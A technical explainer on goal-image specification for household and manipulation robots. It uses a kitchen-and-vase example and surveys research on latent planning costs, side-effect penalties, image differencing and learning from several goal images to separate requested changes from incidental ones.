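# Telling requested changes from accidental ones when the goal is an image of the whole scene

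## Why a picture of the whole scene asks for too much

A goal image shows how a whole scene, such as a tabletop or a kitchen, should look when an agent has finished its work. The agent is usually a real or simulated robot. Some differences between the picture and the current scene are requested changes, which the person who supplied the picture wants the agent to make. Others are incidental, and exist only because the world happened to look that way when someone took the picture. An agent that follows the picture literally will try to remove both kinds of difference. Telling them apart is partly a problem in robotics and partly one in AI safety, where researchers study how to stop a machine from changing more of the world than its task requires.

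Goal images are common in work on rearrangement, the task of bringing a physical environment into a specified state. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposed the task as a shared test for embodied AI, meaning AI systems with a physical or simulated body. The goal can be specified with object coordinates, a sentence, a set of logical conditions or an image. An image is convenient because the user only has to take a photograph. The user can also swap one goal image for another without training a new reward predictor (a network that scores progress on a task), an advantage that *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* (2026) cites.

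### Planning towards a picture

The usual recipe, which Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Aim Short to Reach Far*, set out in a compact form, needs two neural networks. The first, an encoder, turns an image into a list of numbers. Call the encoded current image z and the encoded goal image g. The second network, F, predicts how z would change if the agent carried out a short block of actions u. The planner then gives each candidate block a cost:

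cost(u) = ‖F(z, u) − g‖²

This is the squared latent distance between the predicted outcome and the goal, where "latent" means that the planner compares encoded images rather than the scenes themselves. The agent carries out the block whose predicted outcome is closest to the goal by this measure, looks at the scene again and repeats the procedure. To find good candidates, planners often use the cross-entropy method, which samples many action blocks, keeps the best-scoring ones, samples new blocks around those, and repeats for several rounds. Liu and colleagues ran 30 rounds of 300 candidates, with five actions per block.

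The method works on physical robots, at least for simple tasks. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a model whose predictor learned from about 62 hours of robot arm video, with no labels for the task or whether the arm succeeded. The researchers then ran the model on arms in two laboratories absent from the training data. Given a single goal image, it moved the gripper to within 4 cm of the target position. When the task was to pick up an object and place it elsewhere, the researchers supplied two intermediate images as well as the final one.

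The cost compares one encoded image with another and has no term for the task. Liu and Ding (2026), in *DOCK*, found that background and robot dominate the comparison. This does little harm to anyone's belongings in the usual experiments, because the start and goal images have few unrelated differences. *Rethinking World-Action Model for Compositional and In-Context Robotic Manipulation* (2026) uses the last frame of the same demonstration as the goal image during training, and the user's own image replaces it only when the system is in use. Liu and colleagues pair each starting image with one from later in the same recording. In the household benchmarks that *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) reviews, start and goal differ only in the position, rotation and attributes of objects. But a photograph from a few weeks ago may differ from the current scene in ways unrelated to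 the task, such as which furniture is in the room.

### A kitchen and an old photograph

Suppose the owner of a household robot shows it a photograph of the kitchen and tells it to make the room look like that. The owner only wants the mug put back on the shelf and today's newspaper taken out, but the photograph is some weeks old and differs from the present scene in six ways.

| What differs | In the photograph | In the kitchen now | Status |
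|---|---|---|---|
| Mug | On the shelf | On the table | Requested |
| Newspaper | None | Today's paper, on the table | Requested |
| Vase | None | On the table; the owner bought it after taking the photograph | Incidental |
| Chair | 40 cm from its present place | In front of the shelf, blocking it | Incidental, but the robot has to move it to reach the shelf |
| Light | Morning light | Light from later in the day | Beyond the robot's control |
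| Robot's arm | In one resting position | In another | The robot's own body |

Suppose each difference between the kitchen and the photograph adds one unit of distance, so the robot starts at six. It can remove every difference except the light. That would reduce the distance to one, but it would put the vase in the bin. If the robot leaves the vase alone, the lowest distance it can reach is two. A robot that chooses the outcome nearest the goal would therefore throw the vase away.

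A weak planner may never get that far. Liu and colleagues found that, for goals 100 to 150 actions away, a planner aiming directly at the final image succeeded in 9.2% of trials on average. Its success rate rose to 59.8% when they aimed it at intermediate images from recorded experience. This kind of progress doesn't protect the vase, because a planner that reliably reaches its goal image will also reliably remove anything missing from that image.

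In *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) call goals that specify a complete state "too specific". An instruction like "grow any plant" only requires at least one plant to get bigger, whereas a goal state fixes the position and size of every object. They add that agents cannot change much of a state, such as the colours of most objects in their simulated world. In the kitchen example, the morning light is such a feature. They wanted to explain why two families of learning methods are hard to compare fairly, so they did not examine what happens when an over-specific goal is achievable but unwanted.

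In Batra and colleagues' formal account of rearrangement, a task can have many acceptable end states, and the goal image depicts one of them. The owner would accept kitchens with the chair in various places and the arm in any position, but all of them contain the vase. The photographed kitchen has no vase, so it is not an acceptable end state, and a robot that reproduced it perfectly would fail.

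### Why the usual definition of a side effect gives no help

The standard protection against unwanted changes is an impact penalty, a term that the designer adds to the agent's objective to penalise changes to the world. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) divides the penalty into a baseline, which is the state of the world that the actual state is compared with; a deviation measure, d, which measures the gap between the two; and a weight, λ, which sets how much impact counts against success. The agent then maximises its task reward minus λ times d. In two of the paper's examples, an agent crossing a room can save a little time by walking through a vase, and an agent making an omelette has to break eggs. With a suitable λ, the penalty outweighs the small gain from the shortcut but not the large gain from the omelette, so the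 task reward separates intended effects from unintended ones. It cannot do this when the task is to match a photograph, because removing the vase brings the kitchen one unit nearer the photograph, and so does removing the newspaper. If the penalty is λ for each object the robot disturbs, the robot does best by removing both when λ is below one and neither when λ is above one, so no weight makes it remove the newspaper and keep the vase.

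The problem is more basic than the choice of weight. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) defines a side effect as any change that results from a plan and that the goal did not explicitly prescribe. The paper uses STRIPS, a planning formalism in which a state is a set of facts and a goal lists some facts that must hold at the end. Any state containing those facts counts as success. Suppose the robot's goal lists only two facts, that the mug is on the shelf and that the table is free of newspaper. A plan that also puts the vase in the bin changes a fact the goal does not list, so the vase's removal is a side effect, and the robot can look for a plan without it.

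The side effects of a successful plan are the changes it makes to facts about the kitchen whose values the goal doesn't fix. The more facts the goal fixes, the fewer are left in which a side effect could occur. If the goal fixes all of them, no successful plan has any side effects, whatever it does to the vase. (STRIPS goals list only facts that must be true. A photograph also fixes what is absent, so this argument needs goals that can require a fact to be false.) A picture of the whole scene comes close to this limit because it fixes every visible fact. None of the changes it shows can be a side effect, and a planner that minimises side effects has no visible ones to minimise, because all successful plans end in the same visible state.

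The argument holds only for what the camera can see. Batra and colleagues point out that an image can also specify too little, because an object outside the frame could be anywhere and a picture may not show that one thing should be inside another. If the robot stuffed the newspaper into a closed cupboard, the kitchen would match the photograph as well as if it had taken the paper out. A complete goal does protect whatever already matches the photograph. A kettle that stands in the same place in the photograph and in the kitchen is safe because moving it would make the match worse, so the danger is limited to things that differ between the two.

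One could blame the definition of a side effect instead. Klassen and colleagues offer another, under which a plan has a side effect if it makes another agent's goal unachievable. This definition still works when the goal describes the whole scene, because it doesn't depend on what the goal lists. It protects the vase, which the owner may want for flowers, but it also protects the newspaper, since throwing it out would stop anyone from reading it. To separate the two cases, someone would have to specify how much each possible future use matters.

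### The frame problem, with the wrong default

The underlying difficulty is the frame problem, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. It is the difficulty of stating everything that stays the same when something changes. *Reasoning About Action and Change* (2024) gives the example of ten light bulbs, each on or off, which have 1,024 possible configurations. A naive description of flipping one switch has to account for all of them, although only one bulb changes. Logicians at first wrote down what stayed the same as separate rules, called frame axioms. *Reasoning about Noisy Sensors and Effectors in the Situation Calculus* gives the example that an object keeps its colour when a robot drops something. The number of such rules soon becomes unmanageable. STRIPS instead assumes that whatever an action does not list stays the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's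 *The Frame Problem*, the technical version of the problem is more or less solved.

The same difficulty arises for instructions. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, draw this parallel, noting that a designer who wants to rule out side effects must consider every aspect of the world that the agent should leave alone. People who give each other instructions rely on a default much like the one in STRIPS. Someone who asks for the mug to go on the shelf and the newspaper to go out expects everything else to stay as it is now. A photograph, unlike an instruction, specifies how every visible thing should be, so it leaves nothing visible for that default to cover. But it specifies everything as it was on the day the owner took the picture.

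A goal that specifies less need not make the agent less capable. *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?* (2026) tested a planner that receives the scene as a cloud of points in space, and compared giving it a complete observation of the goal state with giving it a short list of target positions, which a small network converted into an encoded goal. When that network also received the current observation, at least one version of it came within one standard deviation of the complete observation's success rate in every comparison. In the cube-moving task, where the target didn't specify the position of the robot's arm, removing the current observation lowered success by up to 10 percentage points. The network seems to have used the current scene to fill in what the target left out, which is the default that people expect. However, someone had already chosen which positions to include in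 the target, which the owner of the photograph has not done.

### Two ways to get the kitchen wrong

An agent's authorised set is the set of changes it treats as permitted. In the kitchen, this set should contain changes to the mug, the newspaper and the chair, as well as the movements of the robot's own arm. Moving the chair belongs in the set, although nobody asked for it, because the mug cannot reach the shelf otherwise. A collateral change is one that was neither requested nor needed, such as throwing out the vase.

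Wrongful authorisation means treating an incidental difference as requested. For example, the robot sees a vase in the kitchen that isn't in the photograph and throws it out. Wrongful refusal means treating a requested or necessary change as collateral. The robot might leave the newspaper on the table because it was there at the start, or refuse to move a chair that is in the way, so the mug never reaches the shelf. A robot can avoid wrongful refusal by making every change the picture shows, or avoid wrongful authorisation by doing nothing, but each policy leads to the other error.

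The kitchen is a hard case because the vase and the newspaper are the same kind of visible difference. Both appeared on the table after the owner took the photograph, and the robot would remove either with the same movement into the same bin. Batra and colleagues include a "do no harm" test in their benchmark, which can check that objects unrelated to the task have not moved, but the designer of such a test already knows which objects those are. The current scene alone doesn't show which object to remove either. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) argue in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that a room in which people have been living already reflects what they want, so its current state is evidence about their preferences. That is a reason to keep the vase, which somebody chose and set on the table, but somebody also put the newspaper there. General knowledge does favour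 the right answer, since people throw newspapers away and keep vases, but it comes from outside the two images and would mislead the robot in a house where someone was saving the paper for an article.

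## Listing the differences between the current scene and the goal image

The six differences in the kitchen were listed in a table, but a robot has to find them from the pixels of two images. Mistakes at this step are hard to correct later. The robot has no reason to make a requested change that is missing from its list, and a false entry can lead it to touch something that is the same in both images.

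### Subtracting one image from the other

The simplest method subtracts the colour of each pixel in the current image from the colour of the same pixel in the goal image, giving zero where the two match. The vase and the newspaper each produce one patch of difference on the table. The mug produces two, one where it stands now and one on the shelf. The subtraction doesn't connect them, so a mug that has moved looks the same as one object vanishing and another appearing. The change in light alters almost every pixel. If someone has nudged the camera, every edge in the room shows up as a difference, even if no object has moved.

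Groth, Hung and colleagues (2020), in *Goal-Conditioned End-to-End Visuomotor Control for Versatile Skill Primitives*, built a robot controller on a version of this idea. They used dynamic images, which condense a sequence of frames into a single image by adding the frames together with different weights. In a sequence of H frames, the weight of frame t is

α(t) = 2(H − t + 1) − (H + 1)(h(H) − h(t − 1))

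where h(n) is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n and h(0) is zero. With two frames, the current image and the goal image, the weights come to −½ and +½. The dynamic image is then just half the difference between the two, which the method rescales so that a network can read it like an ordinary picture. Anything that looks the same in both images cancels, leaving the object's two positions and the change in the robot's pose.

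In the simulated test, the robot had to put one of two small cubes on one of two pads, and only the goal image showed which cube and which pad. A controller that used the dynamic image to compare the current scene with the goal succeeded in 61.4% of pick-and-place trials, against 33.7% for a version that subtracted encoded images instead. The researchers then played a video of shifting rainbow colours in the background. The encoded-image version followed the colours, reaching the cube in 0.5% of trials and never placing it. The dynamic-image version reached the cube in 94.1% of trials and placed it in 26.5%. Subtraction alone can't explain the dynamic-image version's better result, because a changing background doesn't cancel out. The network that processed the difference image had probably learned to discount some of the background changes that remained.

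Neither version had to deal with an incidental object. Each goal image in training was the last frame of an expert demonstration, so any cube that differed was one the robot had to move. The controllers also did badly when the goal image hid part of the result. In one task the robot had to drop a nut over a cone, and the nut almost covers the cone in the goal image. The best version succeeded in 6.2% of trials, though the unfamiliar shapes may account for some of that failure.

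Subtraction also weights each difference without regard to its importance. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, measured this in Meta-World, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks. Moving only the robot's hand by 5 cm changed the raw pixels 6.3 to 35 times as much as moving only the object off target by the task's margin for success.

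### Comparing encoded patches

Planners that aim at a goal image now mostly use latent distance, and many of their encoders give each patch of the image its own list of numbers. With N patches and D numbers per patch, the distance is

c = (1/ND) Σᵢ Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ − gᵢⱼ)²

where zᵢⱼ is number j for patch i in the predicted image and gᵢⱼ is the corresponding number in the goal image. *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum* uses 256 patches with 1,280 numbers each. The formula adds up all 327,680 squared differences and averages them, so the planner ends up with a total and no list. A small total could come from many slight differences or from one missing vase.

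Liu and Ding tested whether a planner's distance to the goal image measures progress on the task. A planner can fail because it predicts the wrong outcome or because its distance doesn't measure the task, and a success rate alone does not show which. To remove prediction error, they took 360 states from six kinds of simulated manipulation task and ran 300 candidate action sequences from each state in the simulator itself. They scored images of the actual outcomes against the goal image, then compared the resulting ranking with one based on the simulator's true positions. The rank correlation averaged 0.026, where 1 means the rankings are identical and 0 means they have no tendency to rise or fall together. When a learned model predicted the outcomes instead, the average was 0.006, so perfect prediction would hardly have helped. In the 87 states where some candidates succeeded and others failed,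 the image scores ranked a successful candidate above a failed one 51.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

Liu and Ding then used the simulator's exact outlines to divide the cost among regions of the image. Background patches accounted for 64.12%, the robot for 33.09% and the object for 2.80%. The variation in cost between candidates decides which one wins, and the object accounted for only 0.31% of that variation.

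These shares probably understate the object's influence. The encoder computes each patch's numbers partly from the other patches, so moving the object can also change the numbers for the background patches, and the 2.80% leaves out those changes. The candidates in the pure placement tasks also barely moved the object, because the robot was not touching it in 59 of 60 states. In the median state, the object's distance from its goal varied by only 6.7 mm across the 300 candidates, so there was very little progress for the cost to measure.

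A separate benchmark of 21 placement tasks in simulated kitchens is a fairer test, because the robot starts with the object already in its gripper. Liu and Ding also removed the robot's arm from the images. The distance over the full image still had a rank correlation of at most 0.11 with the object's true distance from its goal, for all six encoders. A much simpler measure, the distance between the centres of the object's outlines in the candidate and goal images, reached 0.87.

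Sakib and colleagues reached a similar result with a different planner. In Meta-World, patches showing the robot filled about half the image and accounted for 72 to 79% of the distance. Even with exact simulator outcomes, the planner completed none of 72 episodes that involved moving an object. The encodings still contained the object's position, since a linear readout located it to within the margin for success, but the distance loses that information by averaging it with everything else. Liu and Ding's readouts from the whole image could not rank placements, with correlations of about 0.01, but the outcomes they had to separate were often only millimetres apart.

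Suppose the cost in the owner's kitchen divided in the same proportions as in the 360 states, with the four movable objects together taking the object's share. Returning the arm to its photographed position would then reduce the cost almost twelve times as much as matching the mug, newspaper, vase and chair to the photograph. The robot might therefore move its arm to the right place and leave everything else where it is. The vase would be unharmed, but the mug and the newspaper would still be on the table.

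A patch distance also ignores obstacles. *Learning Latent Goal Costs* illustrates this with a ball in a room divided by a wall, comparing a rendered image of the ball at every permitted position with the goal image. Some positions across the wall from the goal scored well because the images looked similar, although the ball would have needed a long detour through the doorway to reach it. In the kitchen, such a distance would reflect that the chair is out of place, but not that it blocks the shelf.

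### Listing objects and their positions

An object list is closer to what the robot needs. To make one, software separates each image into objects, matches each object with its counterpart in the other image, and records any change in position or state, such as from open to closed. The mug's two marks become one entry for its move from the table to the shelf. Another entry records the chair's 40 cm shift, and the newspaper and the vase are listed separately as absent from the photograph. The robot needs those separate entries to treat the newspaper and the vase differently.

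Liu and Ding's method, DOCK, measures progress on one such entry. It averages the encoded patches inside the object's outline, and a small network converts the average into three coordinates. The training data come from the robot's own movements. An object moves with the gripper while the robot holds it, so the distance it moves can be calculated from the joint angles. Liu and Ding collected 404,397 pairs of images this way and trained the encoder and the network so that the difference between the object's coordinates in each pair matched the measured movement. The planner then minimises the distance, in metres, between the object's coordinates in the candidate and goal images.

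With this cost function, the planner brought the object to within 15 cm of its goal in 15 of 21 tasks, as many as a planner that used the true distance. A planner that used the distance between unmodified encodings solved at most 9, and only when it was given the object's outline. When it compared all patches instead, it solved at most 8, or 3 when the arm was visible. DOCK also did worse with the arm in view, solving 12 tasks with one encoder and 9 with another.

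The simulator gives DOCK the outline of the relevant object in both images, so the method measures a requested change that someone has already identified. Liu and Ding note that segmentation software could supply the outlines on a robot with a camera. The kitchen robot would then have outlines for the mug, the newspaper, the vase and the chair, but someone would still have to choose among them, perhaps by marking a mask.

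A position-based cost also cannot represent removal. In one of the 21 tasks, the goal image hides the object, so there is no outline to aim at and the robot stays still. The robot would likewise leave the newspaper on the table, because the photograph contains no newspaper and so gives no position to move it to. A list of differences can record an object as "absent", which solves the problem for the newspaper, but the vase would get the same entry. An object absent from the image might also have been in the room but out of sight.

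Object lists have errors too. Software that matches objects by appearance may not recognise the mug if its handle is turned away from the camera. The list would then include one mug to remove and another to find. Afternoon light might make a white kettle look yellow, so that the software records it as a different kettle. The kettle was protected from changes as long as it matched the photograph, but the false entry would mark it as something to change.

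The list also leaves out some differences. A spill has no clear outline, and software with a fixed set of categories omits whatever falls outside them. The centre of an outline gives little information about orientation, so an upside-down mug in the right place could count as a match. The arm can also hide the object. In the 21 tasks, the rank correlation for the centre of the outline fell from 0.87 to 0.45 when the arm was visible. Liu and Ding penalised any candidate with the object out of sight, which may explain part of the fall.

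### Training a network on what differs

A network can learn to focus on the differences instead of computing them by a fixed rule. An early example is *Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020), which starts from the problem that a network with limited capacity cannot predict everything in a scene well. If the task is to pick up a pen from a cluttered desk, a network that learns to predict the whole image uses much of its capacity on the clutter.

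They first worked out where accuracy matters. Suppose a planner chooses the action sequence with the lowest predicted cost. Let c₁ be the true cost of the best sequence and cᵢ the true cost of another. The planner's choice will be within ε of the best if the error on the best sequence is below ε, and the error on every sequence worse than c₁ + ε is below

(cᵢ − c₁) − ε

The worse a sequence is, the less accurate the network has to be about it, so accuracy matters mainly for sequences that lead near the goal. One could give those sequences more weight in training. But that requires a good measure of distance from the goal, and Nair and colleagues considered pixel distance "not particularly meaningful".

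One method trains a network to take the current image s(t), the goal image g and an action, and predict g − s(t+1), the difference from the goal that would remain after the action. The training data came from a simulated robot that acted at random for 2,000 episodes. The method cut these episodes into 30-step clips and treated the last frame of each clip as the goal, so nobody had to label the data. The difference shrinks to zero as a clip approaches its last frame, which makes states near the goal easier to predict.

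The errors shifted as the theory predicted. Over 1,000 random action sequences, the goal-aware network had the highest average error of the methods compared, but by far the lowest error on the ten best sequences. In tests with blocks and a door, its success rate was 10 to 20 percentage points higher than the alternatives' in three of four tasks.

Nair and colleagues call the parts of the scene that the network focuses on "relevant", but it selects them because they differ from the goal. This distinction hardly mattered in their training data, since the robot itself had produced the differences in an otherwise still scene. In the kitchen, both the vase and the newspaper differ from the photograph, so the network would learn to predict both. Nair and colleagues expected changing light and moving distractors to cause trouble for this reason, and thought a person would probably have to indicate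 which kinds of variation matter.

Ignoring whatever already matches the goal image also has a drawback. In one of the paper's examples, a poor action sequence hits blocks that are not part of the task. A standard network predicted how those blocks would move, but the goal-aware network did not model the collision at all. Although this is only an illustration, it matters for the kettle because matching the photograph protects it only if the planner's predictions include the kettle falling.

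Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DAGR*, apply a related idea to the encoding of the goal. Most methods give a goal the same encoding whatever the current state is, and leave the policy, the network that chooses actions, to work out what remains to be done. DAGR adjusts the goal's encoding to the current state. It turns both into the same number of chunks, up to 16, and calculates the mismatch in each:

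Δₜ = ‖sₜ − gₜ‖ / (maxₖ ‖sₖ − gₖ‖ + 0.000001)

Here sₜ and gₜ are chunk t of the state and of the goal. A value near one marks a chunk where they still differ, and DAGR uses the values to steer the network towards those chunks. Because the formula divides by the largest mismatch, some chunk always scores about one unless the state and the goal are nearly identical. Once the robot had put the mug away and taken the newspaper out, the largest remaining difference, possibly the vase, would score about one.

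The results give little evidence that the map helps. DAGR raised a simulated four-legged robot's success rate in a large maze from 28% to 82%, but lowered the success rate in a task with two cubes from 60% to 35%. When Lei and colleagues removed the mismatch term, the success rate in the maze was 85.4%, the same as with the full method in that comparison. They attribute the gain mainly to a gated connection, which controls how much the network adjusts the original encoding of the goal. They also point out that the chunks do not correspond to objects, so even an accurate map would not list the objects to move.

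None of these methods could determine what the owner wanted by comparing the images more accurately. A second owner could have the same kitchen and the same photograph but want the vase gone and the newspaper kept. Any method that uses only the current and goal images would produce the same differences for both owners.

### Which differences can come off the list

The robot can remove some entries without knowing what the owner wanted. It can check what caused each difference and whether it could reverse that difference.

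| Difference | What produced it | Can the robot reverse it? | Strike it off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | The time of day | No | Yes |
| Robot's arm | The robot's own movement | Yes | Yes, unless the task is to take up a pose |
| Mug | Someone left it on the table | Yes | No |
| Newspaper | Someone brought it in today | Yes | No |
| Vase | The owner bought it | Yes | No |
| Chair | Someone moved it | Yes | No |

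Differences caused by the camera and the light usually affect large parts of the image in a regular way. Before looking for objects, software can line up fixed features, such as the corners of the room, and correct for overall brightness. Differences in light have to come off the list because the robot may otherwise try to reproduce the morning light in the photograph. It could open the blinds and switch on every lamp, and each of these collateral changes would bring the image closer to the photograph by reducing a difference that nobody cares about. However, a lamp that was off in the photograph and is on now should be listed with the objects, because the owner may want it off.

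The robot's own body is easier to identify, since the joint angles show which pixels the arm covers. The kitchen robot can ignore the arm's pose in the photograph and move freely while it works. Ignoring the pose would be wrong in a task like the reaching test for *V-JEPA 2*, where the gripper's position was the only thing requested. It would also go wrong if the photograph showed the gripper holding the mug and the software removed the mug along with the arm.

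Other events are beyond the robot's control. If a tree outside the window has lost its leaves since the owner took the photograph, the robot can remove that difference from the list. The vase and the newspaper stay on the list because the robot can put either of them in the bin, even though it didn't bring them into the scene. A rule that the robot may only reverse changes it caused would protect the vase, but it would also leave the newspaper on the table and the mug off its shelf.

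A network can learn part of this sorting from experience. Nair and colleagues compared their goal-aware network with several methods, including one that trains an encoder to identify which action the robot took between two images. This training favors keeping information about anything the robot pushes or lifts, including a vase, over information about the light, which doesn't help identify the action. The goal-aware network outperformed this method in all four tasks, but the tests did not examine how well either separates what a robot can control from what it cannot.

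Removing the light and the arm from the list leaves four differences. At one unit each, the robot now starts at a distance of four. It can reach zero by throwing the vase away or one by keeping it, so keeping the vase still adds one unit, as before. With a real patch distance, the shorter list could make the problem worse. The background and the arm made up most of the cost in Liu and Ding's measurements, and without them the planner would focus much more on matching the remaining objects, including the vase, to the goal image.

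A sorting mistake later becomes one of the two errors. If the software mistakes the newspaper for a pattern on the tabletop and removes it from the list, the robot will leave the newspaper there, which is a wrongful refusal. If it mistakes a shadow in the photograph for a dark mat, the robot may look for a mat to put down, which is a wrongful authorisation. The second mistake is easier to correct because the false entry still reaches the stage where the robot considers what the owner wanted, and the robot may reject it there. A difference removed from the list never reaches that stage. When the cause of a difference is unclear, the robot should therefore keep it on the list, mark it as doubtful, and not act on it yet. A tester can measure how often the software makes each mistake by using edited goal images in which the true differences are known in advance.

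## Judging from images alone which differences were requested

Once the robot has ruled out the light and its own arm, four differences remain: the mug, the newspaper, the vase and the chair. It must now judge which of these the owner wants it to remove.

### Taking the picture literally

On the literal reading, the owner wants everything the photograph shows. There is a good case for this policy. The owner can predict what the robot will do by looking at the photograph, and can usually trace a mistake back to it. The robot doesn't guess at anyone's intentions, so it can't guess wrongly. The owner also chooses what the photograph shows, and can protect the vase by including it.

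*Instance-Specific Image Goal Navigation* (2022) sets criteria for choosing goal images in a simpler task, where the robot has to travel to the object in the picture. A good image shows that object clearly and leaves out others the robot might confuse with it. A close-up of the mug on the shelf would meet this standard. Pictures also suit wishes that are hard to put into words. *DegustaBot* (2024), which deals with laying a table to someone's taste, argues that images of finished tables can convey preferences whose verbal descriptions are often ambiguous or cumbersome.

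But to take a careful picture, the owner would have to put the mug on the shelf, take the newspaper out and keep the vase in place, which would leave the robot nothing to do. An old photograph avoids that work, but a robot that copies it exactly will put the vase in the bin. It will also move the chair 40 cm, which happens to clear the way to the shelf.

Some evidence from real robots suggests that unrelated differences cause trouble. In *RT-Sketch*, Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues (2024) compared a robot controller that took a photograph as its goal with one that took a hand-drawn sketch. Both learned from about 80,000 recorded demonstrations. In 15 trials, the researchers added five to nine objects that were not in the goal, and the robot then had to move one object near another. Given a photograph, it often picked up and put down the wrong object. The moved objects ended up an average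 of 7.95 pixels from their goal positions with a photograph and 4.78 with a sketch. The robot also retried excessively in 67% of runs with a photograph and 13% with a sketch, which can knock things off the table.

These figures don't show that the robot was trying to clear the extra objects away. Controllers that imitate demonstrations often fail in scenes unlike their training data, and the researchers attribute this one's confusion to that. But even without the added objects, it retried excessively in 33% of runs of the same skill, which they attribute to it trying too closely to match every detail of the photograph. The sketch controller mostly ignored objects that nobody had drawn. That would save the vase but also leave the newspaper on the table, because a sketch doesn't show whether someone left the newspaper out on purpose or just didn't bother to draw it.

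The literal reading is right if the owner staged the photograph to differ from the kitchen only in the requested ways, but wrong if the owner picked up whatever photograph was handy. If the robot can't tell which the owner did, the choice of reading depends on which mistake is worse.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, examined a similar choice for robots that learn from demonstrations. Some people simply do the task, while others choose actions that will teach the robot what they want. (The paper calls people who simply do the task "literal", which is a different use of the word.) Let H₀ be a person who does the task and R₀ the robot that responds best to H₀. Let H₁ be a person who teaches, and so helps R₀ at least as much as H₀ does, and let R₁ be the robot that responds best to H₁. If U is the payoff that the person and the robot share, then

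U(H₁, R₁) ≥ U(H₁, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₀) ≥ U(H₀, R₁)

The outer two inequalities hold because R₁ and R₀ are each the best response to their own partner, and the middle one holds because H₁ improves on H₀ when the partner is R₀. So a robot that mistakes ordinary behaviour for teaching never does better than one that mistakes teaching for ordinary behaviour.

Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who had moved through grids of coloured tiles, where each of three colours could be safe or costly. Each robot had to work out which of the eight combinations was true. As the theory predicts, the robot that expected teaching did worst with people who were not teaching. It also did slightly, but not significantly, worse than the other robot with people who were trying to teach. This is probably because people vary in how much they teach.

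The result carries over only by analogy, because it concerns demonstrations rather than photographs. But treating every difference as requested assumes that the photograph was carefully staged, which is the less safe assumption.

### One pair of images fits sixteen requests

The owner may or may not want each of the four changes, which gives 2⁴ = 16 possible requests. An owner with any of them could hand over the same photograph of the same kitchen. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a request W after the robot has seen the images I is

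P(W | I) ∝ P(I | W) × P(W)

where P(W) is how probable the request was beforehand. If all 16 requests are equally likely to come with these images, P(I | W) is the same for each and the robot ends up believing exactly what it believed before. The images can only help if some requests make this photograph more likely than others do, and that depends on facts about the owner and the kitchen that neither image contains.

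*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes the same problem in inferring goals from behaviour. A mouse that runs towards some cheese may want that piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. In general, it is hard to distinguish a goal with n propositions from one with the same n and one more. In the kitchen, "the mug is on the shelf and there is no newspaper" is a goal with two propositions, and "there is no vase" would be a third. To tell such goals apart, an observer needs to know what would happen in a different situation, for example if someone replaced the cheese.

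The same uncertainty exists within a requested change. The owner may want the mug exactly where it stood in the photograph, or anywhere on the shelf. *Distill* (2026) describes a system that asks users about such preferences. The user lays out a task as a series of actions, and the system asks whether they care about each action or only its outcome. Someone who wants a doctor to have ibuprofen, for example, may not mind if a nurse delivers it. A robot with only images has to rely on more images, or on assumptions about how the pictured scenes came about.

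### Using several goal images

If the owner supplies five photographs of acceptable kitchens and the chair stands somewhere different in each, its position probably doesn't matter. *DisCo RL* (Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues, 2021) builds on this idea by representing a goal as a probability distribution over states. The agent's reward in a state is the logarithm of that state's probability under the distribution. A single goal image is the special case in which one state has all the probability. Ignoring a feature is another special case, in which every value of the feature is equally probable.

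This format can express any reward that depends only on the state. Given a reward r(s), one can define a distribution p(s) proportional to exp(r(s)). Its logarithm is r(s) plus a constant, and adding a constant doesn't change which behaviour is best. In practice the designer has to choose a family of distributions, and the simplest is the Gaussian. Its reward, leaving out constants, is

r(s) = −½ (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ)

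where μ is the average of the example states and Σ is their covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula becomes

r(s) = −½ Σᵢ (sᵢ − μᵢ)² / σᵢ²

where the Σ is now an ordinary sum and σᵢ² is the variance of feature i. Each squared error counts in inverse proportion to how much that feature varied in the examples.

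Suppose the chair stands at 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 cm along the wall in the five photographs. The variance of its position is 800 cm², so leaving it 40 cm from the average position adds a penalty of 1,600 / (2 × 800) = 1. The mug's position varies by only about a centimetre, with a variance of 1 cm², so leaving it on the table, 100 cm away, adds a penalty of 10,000 / (2 × 1) = 5,000. The robot can therefore reduce the total penalty far more by moving the mug than by moving the chair. Differences in brightness also add little to the penalty if the owner took the photographs at different times of day.

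Nasiriany and colleagues go further and set any entry of Σ⁻¹ smaller than 0.25 to zero. The chair's entry is 1/800, so it would become zero. But whether an entry is kept depends on the units. In metres, the chair's variance is 0.08 and its entry is 12.5, so it would be kept.

The covariance matrix can also capture relationships. If a cup always sits on its saucer but the saucer moves around, the two positions vary together, and the reward will favour putting the cup wherever the saucer is. A single goal image doesn't show whether the cup should be on the saucer, wherever that is, or at one particular point.

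The experiments tested whether 30 to 50 example states were enough for a robot to learn which features to ignore. In one simulated task, an arm had to put a red block in a box and ignore three other blocks. In another, an object could go in any of four locations, which required a mixture of Gaussians. In a third, the robot worked from 48 × 48 pixel images and had to move its hand to a fixed place despite visual distractions. For that task, the researchers fitted the Gaussian to the output of an image encoder trained on 5,000 randomly collected images. The method often did as well as an agent that received the true reward. It consistently beat VICE, an earlier method that trains a classifier to recognise successful states and uses its output as the reward. The comparison may be unfair to VICE, because its developers used hundreds or thousands of examples.

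Few owners would supply even 30 photographs. *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning* (2018) had already addressed this by training a system to learn new objectives from a few examples of success. Its tests included rearranging real objects the system had not seen before.

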